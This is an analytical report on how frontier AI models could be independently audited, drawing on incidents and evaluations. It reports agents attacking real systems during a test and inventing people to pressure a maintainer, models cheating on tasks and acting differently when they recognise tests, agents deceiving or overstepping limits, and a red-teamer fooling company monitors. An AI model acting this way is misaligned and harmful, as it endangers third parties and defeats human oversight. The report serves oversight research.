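Adding more scenarios helps only if they include the situations that cause trouble. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Clean runs on ordinary exercises, however many, would not have measured what its models did in that situation. The company says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

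Single questions can also fail to represent whole conversations. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper by Anthropic, which gives the example of someone who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative. Each message looks innocent, and the purpose is clear only from the whole conversation.

An auditor can sample real conversations to measure known failures and invent scenarios to look for new ones. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, recommends observing the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the evaluator Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both views appear in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

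### Ten runs out of 122

The July test shows that a failure rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, or 8.2%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

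Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The intervals below all use the same method.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
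| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

The rate also does not describe ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. The agents had no specific instruction to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its scope. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute has since tightened internet access and added live monitoring. Even a repeat by AISI would therefore measure something different.

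Other tests gave very different rates for the same model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July test from a particular point in a transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The rate is naturally higher when replays start just before the attack. In Anthropic's simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

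Comparisons between models tested in the same way are more informative. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported on tests in which another AI system simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the rate of completed attacks on outside software at 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. An auditor could reasonably conclude that GPT-6 Astra is more prone to attack than its predecessors, but not that it would do so in 29% of real jobs.

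The ten runs did show that such behaviour is possible. One such run would disprove a company's claim that its models never act outside their instructions, a claim that 112 clean runs could not prove.

### Why failing to find an ability doesn't prove its absence

To *elicit* an ability is to get a model to show the best it can do. A model that succeeds at a task, such as breaking into a particular network, has shown that it can do that task. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, or the tester may have given it poor tools, too little time or a confusing prompt.

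Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts. Ten attempts would all fail about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and more attempts would soon reveal the ability. But if the tester hasn't given the model a program it needs, even a thousand attempts will all fail for that same reason, and the failures would look like overwhelming evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

AISI's hardest test shows why caution is sensible. The institute spent five months building a simulated network with no deliberate weaknesses and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it finished. According to Engadget, AISI stressed that even these results show only the models' minimum abilities. If a developer had declared such networks safe after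 testing GPT-5.6 Sol, that conclusion would have held at most for that model with the tools used in the test.

A model's success in a test can also prove less than it seems to. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The test therefore showed that the models could take over the network from inside, but not whether they could get in from outside. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

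An auditor who finds no dangerous ability should therefore record how hard the testers tried, including their tools, budget, hours and expertise. The practice cases for licensing auditors would also help show how reliable such findings are. If four out of five teams missed a hidden ability in a practice case, readers would know to give little weight to a negative result from those teams.

### When the model recognises the test

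Unlike a factory chimney under inspection, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. They may underperform on a test of dangerous skills, or seem more cooperative than they are. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could therefore look harmless in tests and behave differently in use.

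An audit can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises most of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real runs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 90%, the auditor will measure 0.1% and understate the true rate tenfold. Running more tests of the same kind won't help, because the model will recognise those just as often.

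The published figures are rough and quickly go out of date. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models' awareness of being tested had risen from 1–2% in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. He also found that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it suggests that awareness itself improves test results.

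Later figures may be harder to interpret because they depend on what a model writes down. In August 2026 Transluce found that models behaved somewhat differently depending on whom they thought they were talking to, with lab employees getting more cautious answers, although the effects were small on average. The reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Steinhardt told Krywko that in newer models this is "no longer visible". A drop in measured awareness could mean that a model recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less often.

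A model can also wrongly conclude that a real situation is a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined AISI's July incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a company could dismiss almost any bad test result by pointing out that the model thought nothing was real.

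Anthropic learned not to rely on a model's explanation without checking it. In July it said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted making strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. Financial auditors similarly check managers' explanations.

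### How scoring rules decide the result

To measure how long a task a model can complete, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, gives the tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *b* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's "50% time horizon".

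In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. For example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
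| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester leaves out the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The differences between METR's results are much larger, partly because few of its tasks are long enough to be informative. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its expanded collection would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most useful long tasks.

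METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, but the auditor then depends partly on the client's figures.

If a safety framework required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the three scoring rules but not under METR's standard one. The framework should therefore specify the scoring rule before the test, so that the company can't choose it after seeing the results. The right rule also depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about hacking may see it as evidence of skill.

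Ordinary scoring rules can matter just as much. Anthropic's November paper recommends failing a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in a conversation. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, 18% of 20-answer conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.99^20). A company could truthfully report the failure rate as either 1% of answers or 18% of conversations. The paper also criticises using refusal rates alone, since a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but leave a desperate person without help.

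AI systems often do the scoring, and they make mistakes. They may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from the same developer, or pass an answer containing harmful information because it also includes a warning. An auditor should have experts score a sample by hand, including answers the AI judge passed, since checking only the answers it failed would not reveal the harmful ones it missed.

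### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The best way to test an audit method is to try it on a model with a known fault. Researchers at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from its "reward model", the software that rates answers during training, even when users would not want the result. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the reward model scored recipes with chocolate more highly.

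Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The experiment supports giving auditors deep access, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also had the advantage of knowing they were in an auditing exercise.

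*AuditBench (2026)* turns this kind of exercise into a benchmark for comparing audit techniques on models with hidden behaviours. As with any exercise that uses planted faults, a method that finds them may still miss faults that arise by accident.

Experience with real models has been less encouraging. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not alert it to misalignment as severe as that in its 2026 incidents. It has since added tests for the specific behaviour but expects other gaps remain. According to Help Net Security, AISI says that past incidents help evaluators assess a model, but that how to spot new kinds of failure is an urgent open question.

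The assurance a clean audit gives depends on how often audits catch real problems, and nobody knows that rate for frontier models. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous hidden objective, and audits never raise a false alarm. If audits catch 75% of the bad models, a model that passes still has a 2.7% chance of being bad. If they catch only 25%, the chance is 7.7%, only slightly below the 10% chance before the audit.

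After GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's fairly obvious misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. An auditor can't tell from test results alone whether a better score reflects better behaviour, and has to look at the training and monitoring as well.

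### What materiality could mean for behaviour

A financial auditor can add up errors in pounds and compare the total with a threshold. Model failures such as a wrong drug dose and an attempted break-in have no common unit, so someone will have to decide which behaviour counts as a "material deviation" under the Illinois Act.

| Behaviour is material if... | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
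| it happens too often | More than one failure in 10,000 runs | Treats rudeness and sabotage alike |
| it could cause severe harm | Any real help with a biological weapon | Depends on a guess about what could have happened |
| its expected harm is too high | Over $1 million a year | Needs probabilities that nobody has |
| it breaches a limit on the model's task or on human oversight | An agent attacks a computer outside its exercise | Includes trivial breaches |
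| it would change a decision about the model | A result that would have delayed the release | The company may have set lax rules for release |

American agencies have proposed wording close to the fourth definition. On 16 October 2026 three of them published voluntary practices for handling "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an attacker. The word "significant" excludes trivial breaches, but an auditor would still have to decide which breaches qualify. The definition also excludes misuse, so auditors would need a separate rule for a model that helped a terrorist on request.

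Whether AISI's July incident was material depends on the definition. If only actual harm counted, it would be immaterial, because AISI found none. It would be material if potential harm counted, because only an alert maintainer stopped the malicious code, or if breaching the limits of the task counted, because it plainly did so. A sensible law would treat it as material, for the same reason that a hospital investigates when a nurse nearly gives a patient the wrong drug.

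Judging materiality by potential harm also fits accountants' practice of treating some items as material whatever their size, such as a payment to a director's brother. A legislature could list a few kinds of behaviour that are material even if they occur once, such as attacking outside systems, switching off monitoring, or giving real help with a weapon of mass destruction. For everything else, the auditor could multiply the failure rate by how often people use the model. If one run in 10,000 gives a wrong answer, a product with 10,000 runs a week gives one wrong answer a week, and a product with a million runs a day gives 100 a day.

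The threshold also determines how much testing the auditor has to do, as it does in a financial audit. Verifying a limit of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs with no failures, which is feasible for short questions. For long agent tasks, at $168 a run, that many runs would cost about $5 million, nearly as much as the whole audit in the earlier central estimate. If a behaviour is material even at one occurrence in a million runs, testing the model can't provide enough evidence at a reasonable price, so the auditor would have to rely mainly on testing the controls that are supposed to stop it.

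## Reporting, signing and answering for the opinion

An auditor may have hundreds of findings, but a customer or regulator wants a conclusion. In Illinois the auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied" and list any material deviations, but the Act has no scale for anything between yes and no. Financial auditors have a scale with four forms of opinion. They choose among them depending on whether they found a material error or couldn't get enough evidence, and whether the problem is *pervasive*, meaning that it affects so much of the accounts that readers can't trust them as a whole.

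### The four forms, applied to AI

In the examples below, a developer has promised to test each new model on questions about pathogens before anyone uses it, and to put a filter on any model that scores too high.

| Opinion | In company accounts | In an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified ("clean") | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The developer ran the tests, installed the filters and followed its release rules, apart from trivial lapses |
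| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated matter | The developer complied, except that staff used one model for 19 days before anyone tested it |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are wrong | Managers waived the rules for four of the five models they released |
| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion | The developer withheld its test logs and kept the auditor away from the safety team |

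A disclaimer sounds milder than an adverse opinion, so a developer that expects an adverse opinion has a reason to withhold evidence. The law should attach the same consequences to both when the developer caused the gap in evidence. It shouldn't do so when the gap comes from the limits of current science, for example when no known test could settle whether a model hides its reasoning.

A single opinion on the whole company also works less well than it does in accounting. Nine well-run safeguards don't make up for one failed safeguard against biological weapons, so the auditor would do better to give a separate opinion on each subject in the framework.

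METR's review from May 2026 doesn't fit neatly into any of the four forms. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

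A financial auditor who finds messy books but confirms the balances with the bank can still give a clean opinion, and reports the messy books to the board. An AI auditor should publish both its opinion on the company's conclusion and its judgement of the company's evidence, because a company that reached the right answer on weak evidence this year may use the same method on a more dangerous model next year.

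### A specimen opinion

Larkfield AI, its models and its auditor are imaginary.

> **Independent auditor's report on Larkfield AI, Inc., for 2028**
>
> **Qualified opinion.** In our opinion, Larkfield complied in all material respects with its safety framework (version 3.2) and with section 10 of the Illinois Act during 2028, except in the matter we describe next.
>
> **Exception.** The framework requires a pathogen test before staff use a new model. About 300 employees used the model L-4 for 19 days before Larkfield tested it. L-4 then answered 130 of 200 questions correctly, above the limit of 100. Larkfield has since blocked staff access to untested models, and we confirmed that the block works.
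>
> **Criteria.** We judged Larkfield against its framework and section 10. We did not judge whether the framework is strict enough or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
>
> **Systems examined.** We examined L-4 and L-4 Mini, their filters, the computers that store their weights, and the decisions to release both models. We did not examine L-5, which Larkfield was still training.
>
> **Level of assurance.** We give reasonable assurance on records, security controls and decisions, and limited assurance on model behaviour. We sent 2,000 separately written pathogen requests to L-4. Its filter blocked 1,936 of them, or 96.8% (95% interval: 95.9% to 97.5%), and the framework promises 95%. A person who rewords a request many times may still get an answer.
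>
> **Validity.** Our findings on L-4 lapse if Larkfield retrains it, changes its filter or gives it a tool that we did not test. All findings lapse on 31 March 2030.
>
> **Redactions.** At Larkfield's request we removed two passages on training methods from the public version. Neither affects our opinion.
>
> *Helen Pryce, lead auditor, for Pryce & Holt, 28 February 2029*

The assurance is mixed because the auditor can check almost every release decision but only a tiny sample of what the model might do. If Larkfield had also released L-4 without the filter, the opinion should have been adverse, at least on biological risk.

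A PDF on a company's website will keep circulating after its findings have lapsed, so somebody has to maintain a public register of which opinions are still valid.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* among the first AAL-1 audits. In that report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued for a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors.

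According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it and sample test data. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, since such a penalty might teach it to hide them. Anthropic at first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

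METR graded its disagreements as minor, significant or critical, where a critical one would probably have changed the report's main conclusion. The count fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of the review to 9 and 3 in the final version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. None of the final issues was critical. METR's main remaining objection was that Claude Opus 4 might recognise tests and pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read. METR still agreed that the risk was low for Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1, in part because the models weren't very capable.

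Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction was material to its disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. The only redacted material that affected its assessment concerned differences between models, including how much more effective compute went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR couldn't verify the compute estimates. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

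The interviews were the weakest part. METR wanted to ask employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers whether those answers were true, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. A developer determined to mislead METR might well have succeeded.

METR (2026) repeated the exercise for Opus 4.6 in March and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and let METR read five passages that it had removed from the public version. METR found several of the supporting claims weak and had seen some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to give an opinion before release won't have that evidence.

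### The Frontier Risk Report

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR made its own assessment rather than reviewing a company's argument. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

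METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately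 if they had covered his or her notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so monitors can read the equivalent of those notes.

In a progress report that also thanks its donors, METR describes this as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. The assessment is more informative than agreement with a company's report because it states a limit on what agents could do and predicts how that limit will change. However, METR states its main conclusions for the companies as a group, whereas a statutory auditor would have to sign a separate opinion on each company and identify the one with the weakest monitors. The assessment also had no legal consequences, and about two months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

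### What boards, regulators and the public should receive

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

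KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, because METR was worried about faster development. But Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors could read only the redacted version.

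A company's directors should receive the whole report, including minor faults and recommendations, because they must get the faults fixed. The public needs the opinion, the scope, every material exception and a description of what the company removed. Brundage and colleagues would give regulators the full report "in some cases". In a compulsory audit, regulators should receive it as a rule, since otherwise only the company and its auditor can judge whether a redaction was justified. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

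Sending secrets to an agency creates another place they can be stolen from, so officials could read the most sensitive pages on the auditor's premises. An agency could also copy METR (2026), which sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved there learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

The auditor, not the company, should decide whether a redaction is material. If it is, the auditor could replace the secret figure with a range, or state that the opinion rests on evidence the public can't see. The same rule has to cover evidence a company leaves out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether leaving that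 evidence out was appropriate.

### What a personal signature adds

In Britain, the partner in charge of an audit must sign the report in their own name for financial years starting on or after 6 April 2008. American audit firms sign in the firm's name, but since 2017 they have also had to name the partner on a form that the oversight board publishes in a searchable database.

The evidence that identifying the partner responsible improves audits is mixed. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) studied British companies before and after partners had to sign their reports, and found more qualified opinions, fewer signs of manipulated earnings and higher audit fees after the change. In the United States, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little evidence that naming partners had changed either quality or fees. One possible reason is that an entry in a database feels less personal than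 a signature on the report. Another is that American partners already faced inspections by the oversight board.

Naming the lead auditor presumably works through reputation, since under the Companies Act it creates no extra civil liability for British partners. A lead auditor of AI companies might sign only one or two opinions a year, so outsiders would need a long time to learn who is good. The name would be useful sooner to a licensing body, which could look up everything a careless auditor had signed. British law lets a company leave the name out of the published report if there is a serious risk of violence or intimidation. AI auditors may need the same exception, with the oversight body still holding the name.

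### Whom the auditor can be made to pay

When Touche Niven missed overstated customer debts in the 1920s, a lender that had relied on the accounts lost its money and sued. In 1931 New York's highest court held that the auditors were not liable to the lender for negligence, though they could be liable for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In the *Caparo* case of 1990, British judges similarly held that auditors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders as a body, not to an investor who reads the accounts and buys shares.

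Some American courts let more outsiders sue, and people who buy newly issued shares have special rights. But a stranger harmed in an AI-assisted attack has an even weaker connection to the auditor than the lender had. Under the older rule, only the developer could sue a negligent safety auditor, and a developer that was hiding a problem would be unlikely to sue the auditor for missing it.

Accountants have also limited what they can lose. Many firms are limited liability partnerships, which generally protect partners from paying for a colleague's mistakes. A British company may agree to cap its auditor's liability if shareholders approve and the cap is fair. Germany caps damages for ordinary negligence at €16 million for the audit of a listed company. In American securities cases, an auditor that didn't knowingly break the law usually pays damages only in proportion to its share of the blame.

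Even a share of the damages could ruin an AI auditor. If a model caused $50 billion of damage and a court held the auditor 10% responsible, the auditor would owe $5 billion, or more than 800 years of fees at $6 million a year. This risk helps explain why the largest accounting firms hesitate. Kissin (2025), in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell AI assurance. But Pragasen Morgan of EY warned that firms could face large liabilities if an AI product they had assured didn't work as expected. He added that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance on a model, because models change and don't always react consistently. An opinion that a developer followed its own framework is less risky to sign, because the auditor makes no promise about how the model will behave.

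### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from legal claims if they meet certain conditions. Without one, a single lawsuit could bankrupt a specialist evaluator, and perhaps only large firms with expensive lawyers would take the work. Those firms might protect themselves by writing reports too cautious to be useful. Auditors who try to break into a company's computers, or make a model produce dangerous answers, also need to know that the law permits it.

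The objection to protecting auditors from lawsuits is that they would have less reason to be careful, and victims may find nobody able to pay. Brundage and colleagues therefore want targeted safe harbours that apply only if the auditor follows established best practice and that leave no gap in liability. The first condition is hard to apply until the field agrees on what best practice is.

A legislature could set different rules for claims against the auditor by the developer and by victims. It could bar the developer from suing over any finding that the auditor reached honestly and with reasonable care, because the threat of a lawsuit would discourage adverse opinions. It could cap victims' damages for ordinary negligence at, say, ten times the audit fee, require the auditor to insure up to that amount, and remove the cap for fraud or gross negligence. The developer would stay fully liable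 for the harm its model caused. Victims of a $50 billion disaster would still recover very little from an auditor with $60 million of insurance, so the main purpose of the auditor's liability would be to encourage careful work.

### Telling the authorities

An auditor normally owes the client secrecy, but financial law makes exceptions. After the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991, Britain required bank auditors to take serious concerns directly to the regulator. In the United States, an auditor of a listed company who finds a serious illegal act must tell the managers and make sure the audit committee knows. If they don't fix it, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the securities regulator. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the regulator the report by the end of the next business day. The law protects the auditor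 from private lawsuits over the report's contents.

These steps would suit faults such as a neglected training log or a committee that never meets. They are too slow for a released model that gives real help with a weapon, or for agents attacking outside computers. In those cases the auditor should inform the company and the authorities at the same time. An auditor who finds that managers have falsified evidence should go straight to the authorities, because warning those managers would give them time to destroy more of it.

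If auditors had to report every fault, engineers might stop talking to them, and officials would struggle to find the important reports among the trivial ones. The law could list the few findings that an auditor must report at once, and let the auditor omit the names of employees who helped.

### After an adverse opinion

The American securities regulator doesn't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has given an adverse opinion on them, so companies almost always correct the accounts first. An AI developer can't correct last year's conduct in the same way. If it released an untested model in March, it can only test the model now and change its procedures.

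| Consequence | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | Deals with the cause | The company may promise much and do little |
| Release restriction | Can keep a dangerous model from customers | Doesn't stop internal use, and may make auditors afraid to give adverse opinions |
| Fine | Punishes a breach even if the company has since fixed it | May be cheaper than complying |
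| Nothing automatic | Leaves the auditor free to be frank | Depends on customers, investors or officials to act |

An automatic ban on releases would put the auditor under enormous pressure. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a delay of a few weeks, so it would argue hard for a "qualified" opinion instead of an "adverse" one. A ban would also be the wrong remedy for some faults, such as a failure to keep board minutes.

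It would be better to make the correction plan automatic and leave the rest to a regulator. The company might have 30 days to publish a plan, and the auditor could check after another 90 days whether the company had carried it out. The regulator would have two weeks to decide whether to restrict a particular model, including its use by the company's own staff. Fines would require a separate decision, in which the audit report would be evidence and the company could defend itself. Before any of this, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft audit report. METR published reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's February reports, and auditors could do the same to show what the company changed after seeing their criticism.

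### What readers think an audit promises

The *expectation gap* is accountants' term for the difference between what the public expects from an audit and what the auditor provides. Brenda Porter (1993), who studied it in New Zealand, separated unreasonable expectations, such as a guarantee that every figure is right, from reasonable ones that auditors don't meet because their standards require too little or because they do poor work.

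The gap will probably be wider in AI, because people have a rough idea of what accounts are but few have read a safety framework. Many would take "independently audited" to mean that a model is safe. Larkfield's auditor checked only whether the company kept its promises, and said nothing about L-5. Real reviews are also narrower than they sound. When METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low, it meant the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic's report was not meant to cover other dangers, such as helping novices make biological weapons.

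Clearer wording would help with the unreasonable expectations. The public version should begin by naming the risks that the auditor did not examine, and the law could forbid developers from advertising a compliance opinion as proof of safety. But many people will see only a headline or an advertisement, and accountants have been explaining the limits of their work since the Kingston Cotton Mill case without persuading everyone.

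An auditor's duties should expand to meet the public's reasonable expectations. Most people would expect an auditor who thinks a company's danger threshold is absurdly high to say so, even if the company never crossed it. An Illinois-style compliance audit doesn't clearly require this. A legislature could add the requirement with little added burden by having the lead auditor disclose any serious doubt about the framework in a separate paragraph. The auditor wouldn't have to prove that the framework is inadequate.

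## What compulsory algorithm audits in New York City and the EU have shown

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois Act, but two older laws make companies hire outsiders to check their algorithms. New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large online platforms published their first yearly audits in late 2024. Researchers have studied both sets of reports and criticised much of what they found.

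### How New York audits hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use software to screen, score or rank job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer or in the result, but doesn't need a licence.

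The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The main result is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the software screens 200 men and 200 women, and selects 100 of the men (50%) and 60 of the women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But the city sets no minimum ratio. The employer could publish the 0.6 ratio and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

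When a tool only gives each applicant a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. That comparison may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But suppose the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.33.

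The calculation is standard enough that the audit firm Eticas wrote software to automate it (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). The rest of the audit is less standard. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city lets the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

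### 391 employers, 18 audits

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drew the sample from a pool that deliberately included employers known to have posted audits, so the 5% rate of posted audits may be too high for employers in general.

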